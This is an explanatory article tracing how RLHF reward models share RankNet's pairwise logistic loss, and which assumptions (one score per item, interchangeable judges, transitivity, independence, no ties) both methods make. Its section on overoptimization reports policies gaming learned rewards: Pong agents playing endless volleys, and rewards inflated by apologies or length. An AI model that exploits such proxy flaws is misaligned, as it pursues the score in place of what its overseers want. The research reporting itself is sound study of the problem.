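# Assumptions that language-model reward models share with pairwise ranking in web search

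## How pairwise ranking works and the five assumptions it makes

Pairwise ranking trains a computer program to put items in order, using examples that each pair two items and mark which is better. The examples don't need to include an absolute score for either item. Web search companies began using the method in the 2000s to order the results for a query. AI developers now use nearly the same formula to train reward models, which score an AI assistant's responses during the assistant's training.

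The formula makes five assumptions: a single number can represent each item, differences between judges can be ignored, preferences never run in a circle, every comparison is a separate piece of evidence, and every comparison has a winner, even when the two items are equally good. Search engineers had practical reasons for working this way, which are easiest to see in RankNet, a ranking system that Microsoft developed in the mid-2000s.

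### Ordering the pages for a query

A search engine takes a query and returns a list of pages, with the ones most likely to help at the top. In Microsoft Research's *RankNet*, a look back at ten years of this work, Chris Burges describes the process. A fast filter cuts an index of hundreds of billions of pages down to a smaller but still large set, and a second program, the ranker, puts that set in order. All this has to finish in a few hundred milliseconds because the user is waiting.

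For each page, the ranker receives a feature vector rather than the page itself. A feature vector is a list of numbers that each measure one aspect of the page or of how well it matches the query. One number might be 1 if the title contains a word from the query and 0 if it doesn't. Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, list others that Yahoo used, such as how many links point to the page, how often users click on it and how old it is. The ranker combines these numbers into one score for the page, and the engine sorts the pages by score.

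Engineers traditionally designed the scoring function by hand, but later they began to train it on human judgments. At Yahoo, a professional editor graded a page for a given query on a five-point scale from bad to perfect. A program can learn from such grades by trying to predict them, put pairs of pages in the right order, or order the whole list at once.

In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, the paper that introduced RankNet, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) argue for using pairs because users see only the order of results. If page A appears above page B, a user concludes that the engine ranks A at least as high. The exact grades make no difference to the user, so a program that learns to predict them is solving a harder problem than the search engine has.

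### RankNet step by step

RankNet consists of a neural network that scores pages and a rule for correcting the network. Each training example holds two pages that the engine returned for the same query and a target probability that the first should rank above the second. RankNet never pairs pages from different queries, because the engine doesn't need to rank them against each other.

The network scores the two pages separately. If $x_i$ is the feature vector of page $i$ and $f$ is the network, the score is $s_i = f(x_i)$. RankNet then takes the difference between the two scores and passes it through the logistic function $\sigma$, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability:

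$$P_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the network's estimate of the chance that page $i$ should rank above page $j$. Suppose pages A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are both 0.73. A leads C by 2, so $P_{AC}$ is 0.88. Equal scores would give 0.5. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

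Next, RankNet compares the estimate with the target, written $\bar P_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch by cross-entropy, a standard cost for predicted probabilities:

$$C_{ij} = -\bar P_{ij} \log P_{ij} - (1 - \bar P_{ij}) \log (1 - P_{ij})$$

When page $i$ definitely belongs above page $j$, the target is 1. The second term then vanishes and the cost becomes

$$C_{ij} = -\log P_{ij} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

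Finally, the training procedure adjusts the weights of the network to bring the cost down. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives the clearest derivation. With a target of 1, the slope of the cost with respect to $s_i$ is $-(1 - P_{ij})$, and the slope with respect to $s_j$ is the same number with the opposite sign. Every pair therefore pushes the better page's score up and the worse page's score down by equal amounts, and the push is strongest where the network was most wrong. These are the values for a pair in which page $i$ is the better one:

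| Score difference $s_i - s_j$ | Probability $P_{ij}$ | Cost | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A pair with equal scores still has a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so training keeps pushing apart the scores of pages that should rank differently. For badly misordered pairs, the loss grows almost linearly with the gap between their scores. A squared loss would grow faster, and Burges and colleagues expected linear growth to handle mistaken labels better.

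A page usually belongs to many pairs, and the pushes from those pairs add up. Burges pictures them as arrows attached to the pages in the list. His group first updated the network after every pair, but later found it could add up all the arrows for a query before updating. This cut training time from close to quadratic in the number of pages per query to close to linear.

### The search data and the result

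Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine's English-language US market, each with up to 1,000 returned pages. They computed 569 features for every page. Most came from matching the query against the page's address, title, body and the text of links pointing to it, while some did not depend on the query. Human judges had rated at least one page per query from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match), and unrated pages got a 0.

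When two pages for the same query had different ratings, the page with the higher rating counted as better and the pair got a target of 1, whether the ratings were 5 and 4 or 5 and 1. The ratings came from an earlier effort to evaluate top results, and some pages that judges had marked "poor" were quite relevant. The training set therefore also included randomly chosen unrated pages (2% of those available for training) as examples of low relevance. It had 384,314 feature vectors, which made about 3.5 million pairs.

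To measure success they used NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. It rewards a ranker for placing highly rated pages near the top. For the first 15 results of a query, with $r(j)$ as the rating of the page in position $j$,

$$\text{NDCG} = N \sum_{j=1}^{15} \frac{2^{r(j)} - 1}{\log(1 + j)}$$

where $N$ scales the total so that a perfect ordering gets 1. Before the discount for position, a page with a rating of 5 is worth 31 and a page with a rating of 3 is worth 7.

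The methods that competed with RankNet all learn from individual pages rather than pairs. PRank learns a score and the thresholds that separate one rating from the next, and OAP-BPM averages many PRank models. RankProp trains a neural network to predict target values and keeps revising those values to fit the current order.

| Method | Mean NDCG on test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank, quadratic | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |
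| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 min |
| OAP-BPM | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 min |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.01. The interval for two-layer RankNet does not overlap those of the competing methods, while the interval for one-layer RankNet slightly overlaps RankProp's. The difference between the two RankNets was not statistically significant. All the scores look low, probably in part because judges had rated only about 1% of the test pages, and a relevant but unrated page lowered a ranker's score if it ranked near the top.

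The best evidence on how much of the gain came from using pairs is the one-layer network, a linear model that still beat the other linear systems. The later success inside Microsoft is harder to attribute to pairs. Microsoft Research reports that RankNet significantly improved search results and trained in a couple of hours on one machine, where the previous system had needed several days on a cluster. But the previous system could learn only linear functions, and Burges credits the improvement to the neural network's flexibility. Outsiders could not reproduce any of these results at the time because, as Chapelle and Chang complain, the early papers in the field, including RankNet's, often used proprietary data.

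### Why each page gets its own score

RankNet trains on pairs, but it scores pages one at a time. A network could instead take both pages together and output which is better, but Burges and colleagues ruled this out as "prohibitively slow for many applications". To order 1,000 pages, a ranker that scores single pages needs 1,000 evaluations and a fast sort of the scores. Comparing every pair of pages takes 499,500 evaluations. A sorting algorithm could reduce that to around 10,000, but only if the comparisons never contradicted each other.

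Pairwise ranking originally gave each web page a single score for speed. This choice didn't require anyone to believe that a page's quality really is one quantity.

### Reward models and RLHF

After initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, often without answering the question in it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method for turning such a model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human judgments of which response to a prompt is better, and train a reward model to agree with those judgments. Finally, the language model, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.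 RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

Reward models are used because human scoring is slow and expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly. They instead learned a reward function from a limited number of human comparisons and used it in place of the person. For assistants, the reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer at the end. It takes a prompt and a response, and the extra layer converts the model's final internal state into a single number, which plays the same role as a page's score.

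### The two losses side by side

Work on reward models usually traces the formula to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns that share into the logistic function of a difference in scores:

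$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + p_j / p_i} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ stands for "preferred to". To train a reward model $r$, developers take a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, and minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual choice. This is the result, with RankNet's cost for a target of 1 beneath it:

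$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}\right)$$

$$C = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

Replacing queries with prompts and pages with responses makes these formulas identical. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) make that substitution in *LiPO* and cite the RankNet paper for the loss. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) compares the reward model to a reranker, the part of a search system that reorders the results of an earlier stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry objective as the most common one for reward models.

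"Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent", the paper that introduced RankNet, describes the Bradley-Terry model as too restrictive. Its example is a ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 1. No set of Bradley-Terry strengths can produce these probabilities, because B would need a strength of zero to be sure of losing to A, and then it could not beat C. RankNet's scores cannot produce them either, since the logistic function only approaches 1 as the gap between two scores grows. The two methods use the same formula to link scores to probabilities, but differ in which target probabilities a user may specify.

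### The five assumptions

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the Bradley-Terry assumption in one line. There is some function $r^*$ such that, for every prompt $x$ and every two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\right)$$

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls the model correctly specified when real preferences satisfy this condition. The condition is hard to meet, and developers make further assumptions when they turn judgments into training data.

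#### One score per item

Pairwise ranking assumes that, for a given query or prompt, a single real number represents each item, and that a preference between two items depends only on the difference between their numbers. The function $f$ or $r$ takes one item and returns its number. An accurate but rude response and a polite but wrong one must therefore be scored on the same scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a response's score does not depend on which alternatives the judge saw next to it.

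The model assumes one score per item whether or not it uses the logistic curve. Halpern and colleagues write the general model as $F(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $F$ can be any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 that satisfies $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$. Choosing a different $F$ changes how quickly the prediction approaches near-certainty as the gap in scores grows.

#### Interchangeable judges

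Both losses assume that the probability of preferring one item to another is the same for every judge. Neither loss includes a term for the judge, so two people who disagree about a pair push the same two scores in opposite directions. Suppose seven out of ten judges prefer response A to response B. Considering that pair alone, the pushes cancel when A's score exceeds B's by about 0.85, where the logistic function equals 0.7. Ten identical judges who each picked A 70% of the time would lead to the same scores. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual interpretation of such data, which treats disagreement as noise around a common truth.

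Data preparation can hide disagreement before the formula is applied. Yahoo's guidelines for its editors were mainly meant to reduce disagreement among them. In reward modeling, many developers keep only the majority choice for each pair.

#### Transitive preferences

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Scores guarantee this because if $s_A > s_B$ and $s_B > s_C$, then $s_A > s_C$. They also impose a stronger constraint, that the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The RankNet paper uses this constraint to derive a rule for combining probabilities.

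Burges and colleagues state that their training pairs need not be consistent. Burges later gave the example of a "confused judge" who puts page 1 above page 2, page 2 above page 3, and page 3 above page 1. RankNet's scores cannot reproduce this cycle. If RankNet trains on it alone, every page gets one push up and one push down, and the cost is lowest when all three scores are equal. This could not happen in the 2005 search experiment, because its pairs came from ratings on a single scale, and such pairs never form a cycle.

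#### Independent pairs

Once the scores are given, the result of one comparison carries no information about the result of any other. This assumption comes from adding up the costs. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed judgments most probable. To get the probability of all the judgments together they multiply the probabilities of the single pairs, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

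$$-\log \prod_{n} P_n = -\sum_{n} \log P_n$$

Here $P_n$ is the probability that the model gives to the $n$th judgment. Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if the judgments are independent, and pairs that share a rating are not. If judges give four pages four different ratings, those four decisions produce six pairs, and one careless rating can make three of them wrong.

#### No separate outcome for ties

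A tie is a judgment that two items are equally good. The formula leaves no probability for ties because the probabilities of the two strict preferences sum to 1 ($P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$). The usual data preparation also leaves ties out. Burges's account of RankNet uses only pairs of pages with different labels, as does the pairwise objective that Chapelle and Chang give.

RankNet offers a partial way around this. With a target of one half, the cost is lowest when the two scores are equal. Burges and colleagues tried such targets on artificial data, where they made little difference. Christiano and colleagues used the same target for human judgments. If a judge called two clips of behavior equally good, they recorded a target of one half, and if the judge could not compare the clips, they dropped the pair. But a target of one half doesn't always mean a tie. The RankNet paper introduces it for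 cases where nothing is known about the order of two pages, then uses it for pages that deserve the same rank. It would also fit an evenly divided panel of judges, and the training data would contain the same number in all three cases.

### What the original data format allowed

RankNet's training format restricted preferences less than the model's scores did. Each example consisted of two pages and a target probability, so the data could record a cycle one pair at a time, mark a pair as even, or reflect a divided panel. The 2005 paper suggests measuring the target probability by collecting several people's preferences for each pair. The format could not record who the judge was or whether several pairs came from the same rating.

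Later practice made less use of this freedom, and even the RankNet experiments used only targets of 1 and 0, apart from the one with ties. Reward-model data now usually consist of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Lambert notes that even when judges give ratings or say how strongly they prefer a response, the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference. Liu and colleagues illustrate what this discards with two sets of three responses, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Training methods that use only the order treat the two sets as the same.

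## How the pairwise loss reached reward models, and what changed in its use

RankNet's cost and the reward-model loss are the same logistic formula. According to the published record, reward models got their procedure for learning from comparisons from web search, by way of robotics, but the formula came separately, from statistics and psychology.

### A shared ancestor and a path through robotics

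Reward models for language derive from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots. They credit their formula to the Bradley-Terry model, the Luce-Shepard choice rule and the Elo ratings of chess players. Under the choice rule, which comes from psychology, the chance that a person picks an option is that option's share of the total value of all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Elo ratings use the difference between two players' points to predict who will win. Christiano and colleagues cite no work on search ranking, and the RankNet paper also discusses the Bradley-Terry model, so the two methods seem to have developed from that model separately.

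However, Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and his co-authors, from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group worked on swarms of robots. An expert can seldom write down a reward for a swarm or demonstrate the right behavior, but can often tell which of two attempts is better. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot perform a behavior and an expert rank it against earlier ones. A program fitted a score to the rankings, the robot searched for behaviors with higher scores, and the process repeated. In a simulated maze, where a fixed rule replaced the expert, the robot reached its target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 without the learned score.

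Akrour and colleagues describe this method as inspired by learning to rank, and they fitted the score with SVMrank, Thorsten Joachims's software library. Joachims had used the technique behind it, the ranking support vector machine, in 2002 to train a search engine on its users' clicks. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used the technique again and cited Joachims for it. It is one of the two papers that Christiano's group names, so the path from search to reward models is documented.

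The formula on that path was a different one. A ranking support vector machine describes each behavior by a list of numbers $u$ and scores it with a weighted sum $\langle w, u \rangle$. For every pair $n$ with a better behavior $u_n^+$ and a worse one $u_n^-$, it tries to give the better one a lead of at least 1:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_n \xi_n \quad \text{where} \quad \langle w, u_n^+ \rangle - \langle w, u_n^- \rangle \ge 1 - \xi_n, \quad \xi_n \ge 0$$

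The number $\xi_n$ is the amount by which a pair falls short of the required lead, and $C$ sets how heavily that shortfall is penalized. Once the better item leads by 1, the pair incurs no penalty and no longer affects the weights. Under the logistic loss, a lead of 2 still gives a loss of 0.13, so training continues to widen the lead. The support vector machine also doesn't give a probability that a judge will prefer one item.

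The plan that reward models inherited from search was to fit one score per item to pairwise judgments with a ranking method, then use the score in place of the judge. Christiano's group kept this plan and fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

### From video clips to assistants

The judges in the 2017 experiments compared clips of one or two seconds. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The only change Christiano and colleagues made to the Bradley-Terry model was to assume that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. If the ordinary model gives a preference probability $P$, the adjusted model gives it probability $0.05 + 0.9P$, which never exceeds 0.95.

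In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in simulated robotics. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in under an hour. The paper used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, training the reward model to predict comparisons also worked much better than training it to predict the true scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size.

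Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the method to text. Their judges picked the best of four responses, so that the effort of reading a prompt produced more information. If $y_b$ is the judge's pick, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

This loss is the pairwise loss when there are two responses instead of four. After training with 5,000 such judgments to continue a text in a cheerful or vivid style, the model produced writing that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

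Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to pairs, this time of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the reward model to predict the log odds that judges would choose a summary as the better one, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its chance of winning and its chance of losing. They then used this prediction as the reward that the policy was trained to increase.

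In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to instructions of all kinds, producing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed them. Judges ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the pairwise loss without the allowance for random answers.

Search researchers later made the connection explicit. Jin, Yoon and colleagues, in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, match the parts of the two systems as follows:

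| Web search | Language model |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Collection of passages | All possible responses |
| Retriever, which finds candidates | Language model |
| Reranker, which reorders them | Reward model |

Reward models are also built like search rerankers, which process the query and passage together, as a reward model does the prompt and response. A retriever usually encodes the query and passage separately and multiplies the results, which is fast enough for a huge collection. The closest parallel to reranking is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Training the language model on the reward model's scores corresponds to a standard search technique in which a fast retriever is trained on the output of a slow reranker.

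Jin and colleagues used the comparison between language models and retrievers to bring search methods into language-model training, including the loss of LambdaRank, RankNet's successor. They report average relative gains of 38.9% on AlpacaEval2 and 13.7% on MixEval-Hard, two tests of assistants. This influence from search is direct, though it came twenty years after RankNet. They also note that a language model, unlike a retriever, builds its response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The "collection" of possible responses is therefore far larger. A search index holds about $10^{11}$ pages. The model in Ziegler's experiments chose from 50,257 tokens and wrote 24 at a time, which allows about $10^{113}$ different continuations.

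### Ordering a list and maximizing a reward

A search engine uses scores only to sort pages, so three pages with scores of 2, 1 and 0 appear in the same order as three pages with scores of 200, 1 and 0. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the order of the scores, since it selects the response that ranks first.

Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average score, which depends on the size of the scores. Suppose that a policy can write cautious responses, which always score 1, or bold ones, which score 3 half the time and −2 the other half, and that it cannot predict which bold ones will score 3. Bold responses average 0.5, so training favors cautious ones. If every score $s$ is replaced with $e^s$, the responses keep the same ranking, but cautious ones now average 2.7 and bold ones 10.1, so training favors bold ones.

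The usual training objective makes the dependence exact. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy $\pi$ moves away from the original language model $\rho$:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective satisfies, for any two responses to the same prompt,

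$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\rho(y_1 \mid x)}{\rho(y_2 \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, if the better response scores 1 point higher than the other, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7. If it scores 2 points higher, training multiplies that ratio by 7.4. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

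The policy also writes new text, some of it unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Akrour's group had a mild form of this problem. Their linear score gave zero weight to sensor readings that no earlier robot had produced, so trying something new did not raise the robot's score, and the group had to add a bonus for exploration. A neural reward model scores every response, and if it mistakenly gives an unfamiliar one a high score, training makes similar responses more common.

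### A free constant for every prompt

Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, it doesn't change if every response to a prompt $x$ gets the same added constant $c(x)$:

$$[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

A reward model might therefore give scores of 2 and 1 to the good and bad responses to one prompt, and 12 and 11 to those for another. The training data give no reason to think the bad response that scored 11 is better than the good one that scored 2.

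This constant is harmless for a search engine, which orders each query's pages separately. In theory it is also harmless for a policy, which doesn't choose its prompts, because it changes the reward of every possible response to a prompt by the same amount and cancels in the ratio above. It does matter when a developer treats the scores as absolute measures of quality, for example by rejecting every response below a fixed score or by looking for the prompts on which the policy does worst.

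Developers usually fix the overall level of the scores before they train the policy. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written responses averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 on responses from the original model, and rescaling the variance also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A single shift doesn't correct differences in score level between prompts. The 2017 experiments had less of this problem because they generally compared clips that began from different situations, which fixed the scores of those situations relative to one another and left only the overall level undetermined.

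### Overoptimization

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. Christiano and colleagues observed this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless volleys. The reward model had learned part of the goal, and nobody was judging the agents' behavior as it changed.

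Collecting new judgments while the policy trains can help. Ziegler and colleagues trained two reward models for summarizing Reddit posts. They retrained one throughout on responses from the current policy and trained the other only on responses from the original model. Judges preferred the policy trained with the updated reward model 71% of the time, and the other policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. In the simpler style tasks, the extra judgments made no difference.

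To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained "proxy" reward models on its judgments, optimized policies against the proxies, and checked what the gold model thought of the results. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

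$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty's). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By the time $d$ is 2.7 times as large, the whole gain has disappeared.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score. Larger policies gained less from the optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies. The KL penalty, which Ouyang's group had added to limit overoptimization, raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original model but did not measurably raise the gold score there. In that setup, stopping the optimization earlier would have worked as well.

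The gold score also declines under best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the differences between scores is not the only source of trouble. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses tends to select ones that the reward model overrates, and a larger N makes this worse. A ranker can order most pairs correctly and still be wrong about the few items it scores highest.

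Work since 2022 has found the same pattern in other settings, including direct alignment methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao's curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and that its error is half that of a quadratic fit. Length is a common shortcut to a high score, but correcting for it did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can start before the first pass through the training data ends.

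*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It proposes feeding the policy's internal states back to the reward model so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes. Most earlier work took the proxy as given, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the amount of preference data affects how far a policy can safely move.

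Some newer reward models write out a verdict with reasons instead of producing a number directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies these models and distinguishes, as earlier evaluations did, between a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons and the quality of the policy trained with it. Search engineers could largely rely on accuracy on fixed comparisons, but for reward models this doesn't measure how reliable the scores remain once a policy is trained to maximize them.

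### Web publishers also chased the score

Publishers did try to manipulate search rankers, however, by repeating popular search terms, buying links and building networks of sites that linked to each other. Publishers can also inflate incoming links and clicks, both of which Yahoo used as inputs to its rankers. The list of pages was therefore never quite fixed, because some pages were created in response to how rankers scored them. Search companies had to keep changing their rankers and penalizing offenders.

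This is a fair objection to a sharp distinction between search and reward models on unfamiliar items, and the remaining difference is in how quickly and precisely feedback arrived. A publisher saw only where a page ended up, often long after changing it, and had to guess why. The policy in Ziegler's experiments received an exact score for each of two million responses. The objection is weaker for the size of score differences, since a publisher gains nothing from a higher score unless the page moves up the list.

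### What the scores assume about judges' errors

If the size of a score difference matters, it helps to know what it measures. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what would have to be true of judges for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. Every response has a true value $r$. Judge $A$ perceives this value with an error $b$, and always picks the response that seems better. The chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers $y_1$ is then

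$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = P\big(b(x, y_2, A) - b(x, y_1, A) < r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

This probability equals the Bradley-Terry formula if the difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the errors are normal instead, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927. In both models, the errors have the same spread for every prompt and pair, whether the prompt is an arithmetic question or a matter of taste.

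The gap between two scores measures how reliably judges agree, which can differ from how much better one response is. If a response's only advantage is that it fixes an obvious typo, and it wins 99% of comparisons, its score is 4.6 higher than its rival's. If another response has a much better argument, but only half the judges notice and the other half guess, it wins 75% of comparisons and its lead is 1.1. The policy therefore gets about four times as much reward for fixing the typo as for improving the argument.

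Reward modeling also has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. The Bradley-Terry model suits the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had been compared 1.7 million times, more than 26,000 comparisons per model on average. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, but separate scores would require at least on the order of $N \log N$. Reward models avoid the need for separate estimates by computing scores from features of the text, so a judgment about one response affects the scores of similar ones.

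Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained in this way recovers the true reward differences if the true reward is smooth enough and there are enough comparisons. The guarantee is weaker for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred, because the error bound contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is about 25 times larger at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. Large reward differences are therefore the hardest to estimate, and they also have the strongest effect on the policy.

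They answer that the exact gaps may be unnecessary. If the learned reward puts all responses in the right order, it has the same best response as the true reward, so a reward model needs only what they call order consistency. As a simpler way to achieve this, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response won its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score. They tested it against the Bradley-Terry loss in more than 12,000 runs and found it an effective alternative.

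The order in which a reward model ranks responses is enough for best-of-N sampling and for any search that ends in one best response. It isn't enough for a policy trained on average reward with a KL penalty, because two reward models with the same order can produce different policies, as in the example of the cautious and bold responses. Even where order is enough, the reward model has to correctly order the responses that the optimization finds.

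### Comparisons across prompts

Reward-model data usually pair responses to the same prompt, just as RankNet paired documents for the same query. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical need for this restriction. They assume that judges make fewer mistakes when two responses are further apart in value, and they calculate how the chance of a correct label on a random pair depends on the judges' skill and on how much the responses vary in value. In their example with normally distributed values, multiplying the variance by ten raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%.

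On average, two responses to different prompts differ more in value than two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparing across prompts therefore yields more accurate labels. Such comparisons could also settle the free constant in each prompt's scores, because they link scores across prompts.

When responses to different prompts are compared, some of the added distance between them comes from the prompts, because one question may be easier to answer well than another. The extra accuracy therefore partly reflects differences that the policy cannot control, whereas training the policy requires knowing which response to a given prompt is better. Comparing across prompts also requires judges to decide whether a good poem is better than a correct sum, and to use the same meaning of "better" each time.

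### When the data do not follow the model

Real judgments may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask what training extracts from them. They show that the model fits if, for each prompt, the process that produces the chosen response is independent of the one that produces the rejected response. The score then has a simple meaning:

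$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_+$ is the probability of seeing $y$ as a chosen response and $p_-$ is the probability of seeing it as a rejected one. A developer can meet this condition by using separate generators for good and bad responses. Creating the good response by editing the bad one breaks the condition, and Pukdee and colleagues call this practice a warning sign.

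Suppose 90% of judges prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. No set of scores can match all three figures. In such cases, training still finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developer happened to collect.

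| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Best fit if all pairs are equally common | Best fit if A–C pairs are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The judges hold the same opinions in both cases, but A's lead over C grows from 1.5 to 3.7.

More data of the same kind does not solve this. Pukdee and colleagues built artificial preferences that violate the model and increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The learned scores moved steadily toward the closest fit, but even with the most comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by 0.066 on average. With preferences that follow the model, the error fell to 0.028.

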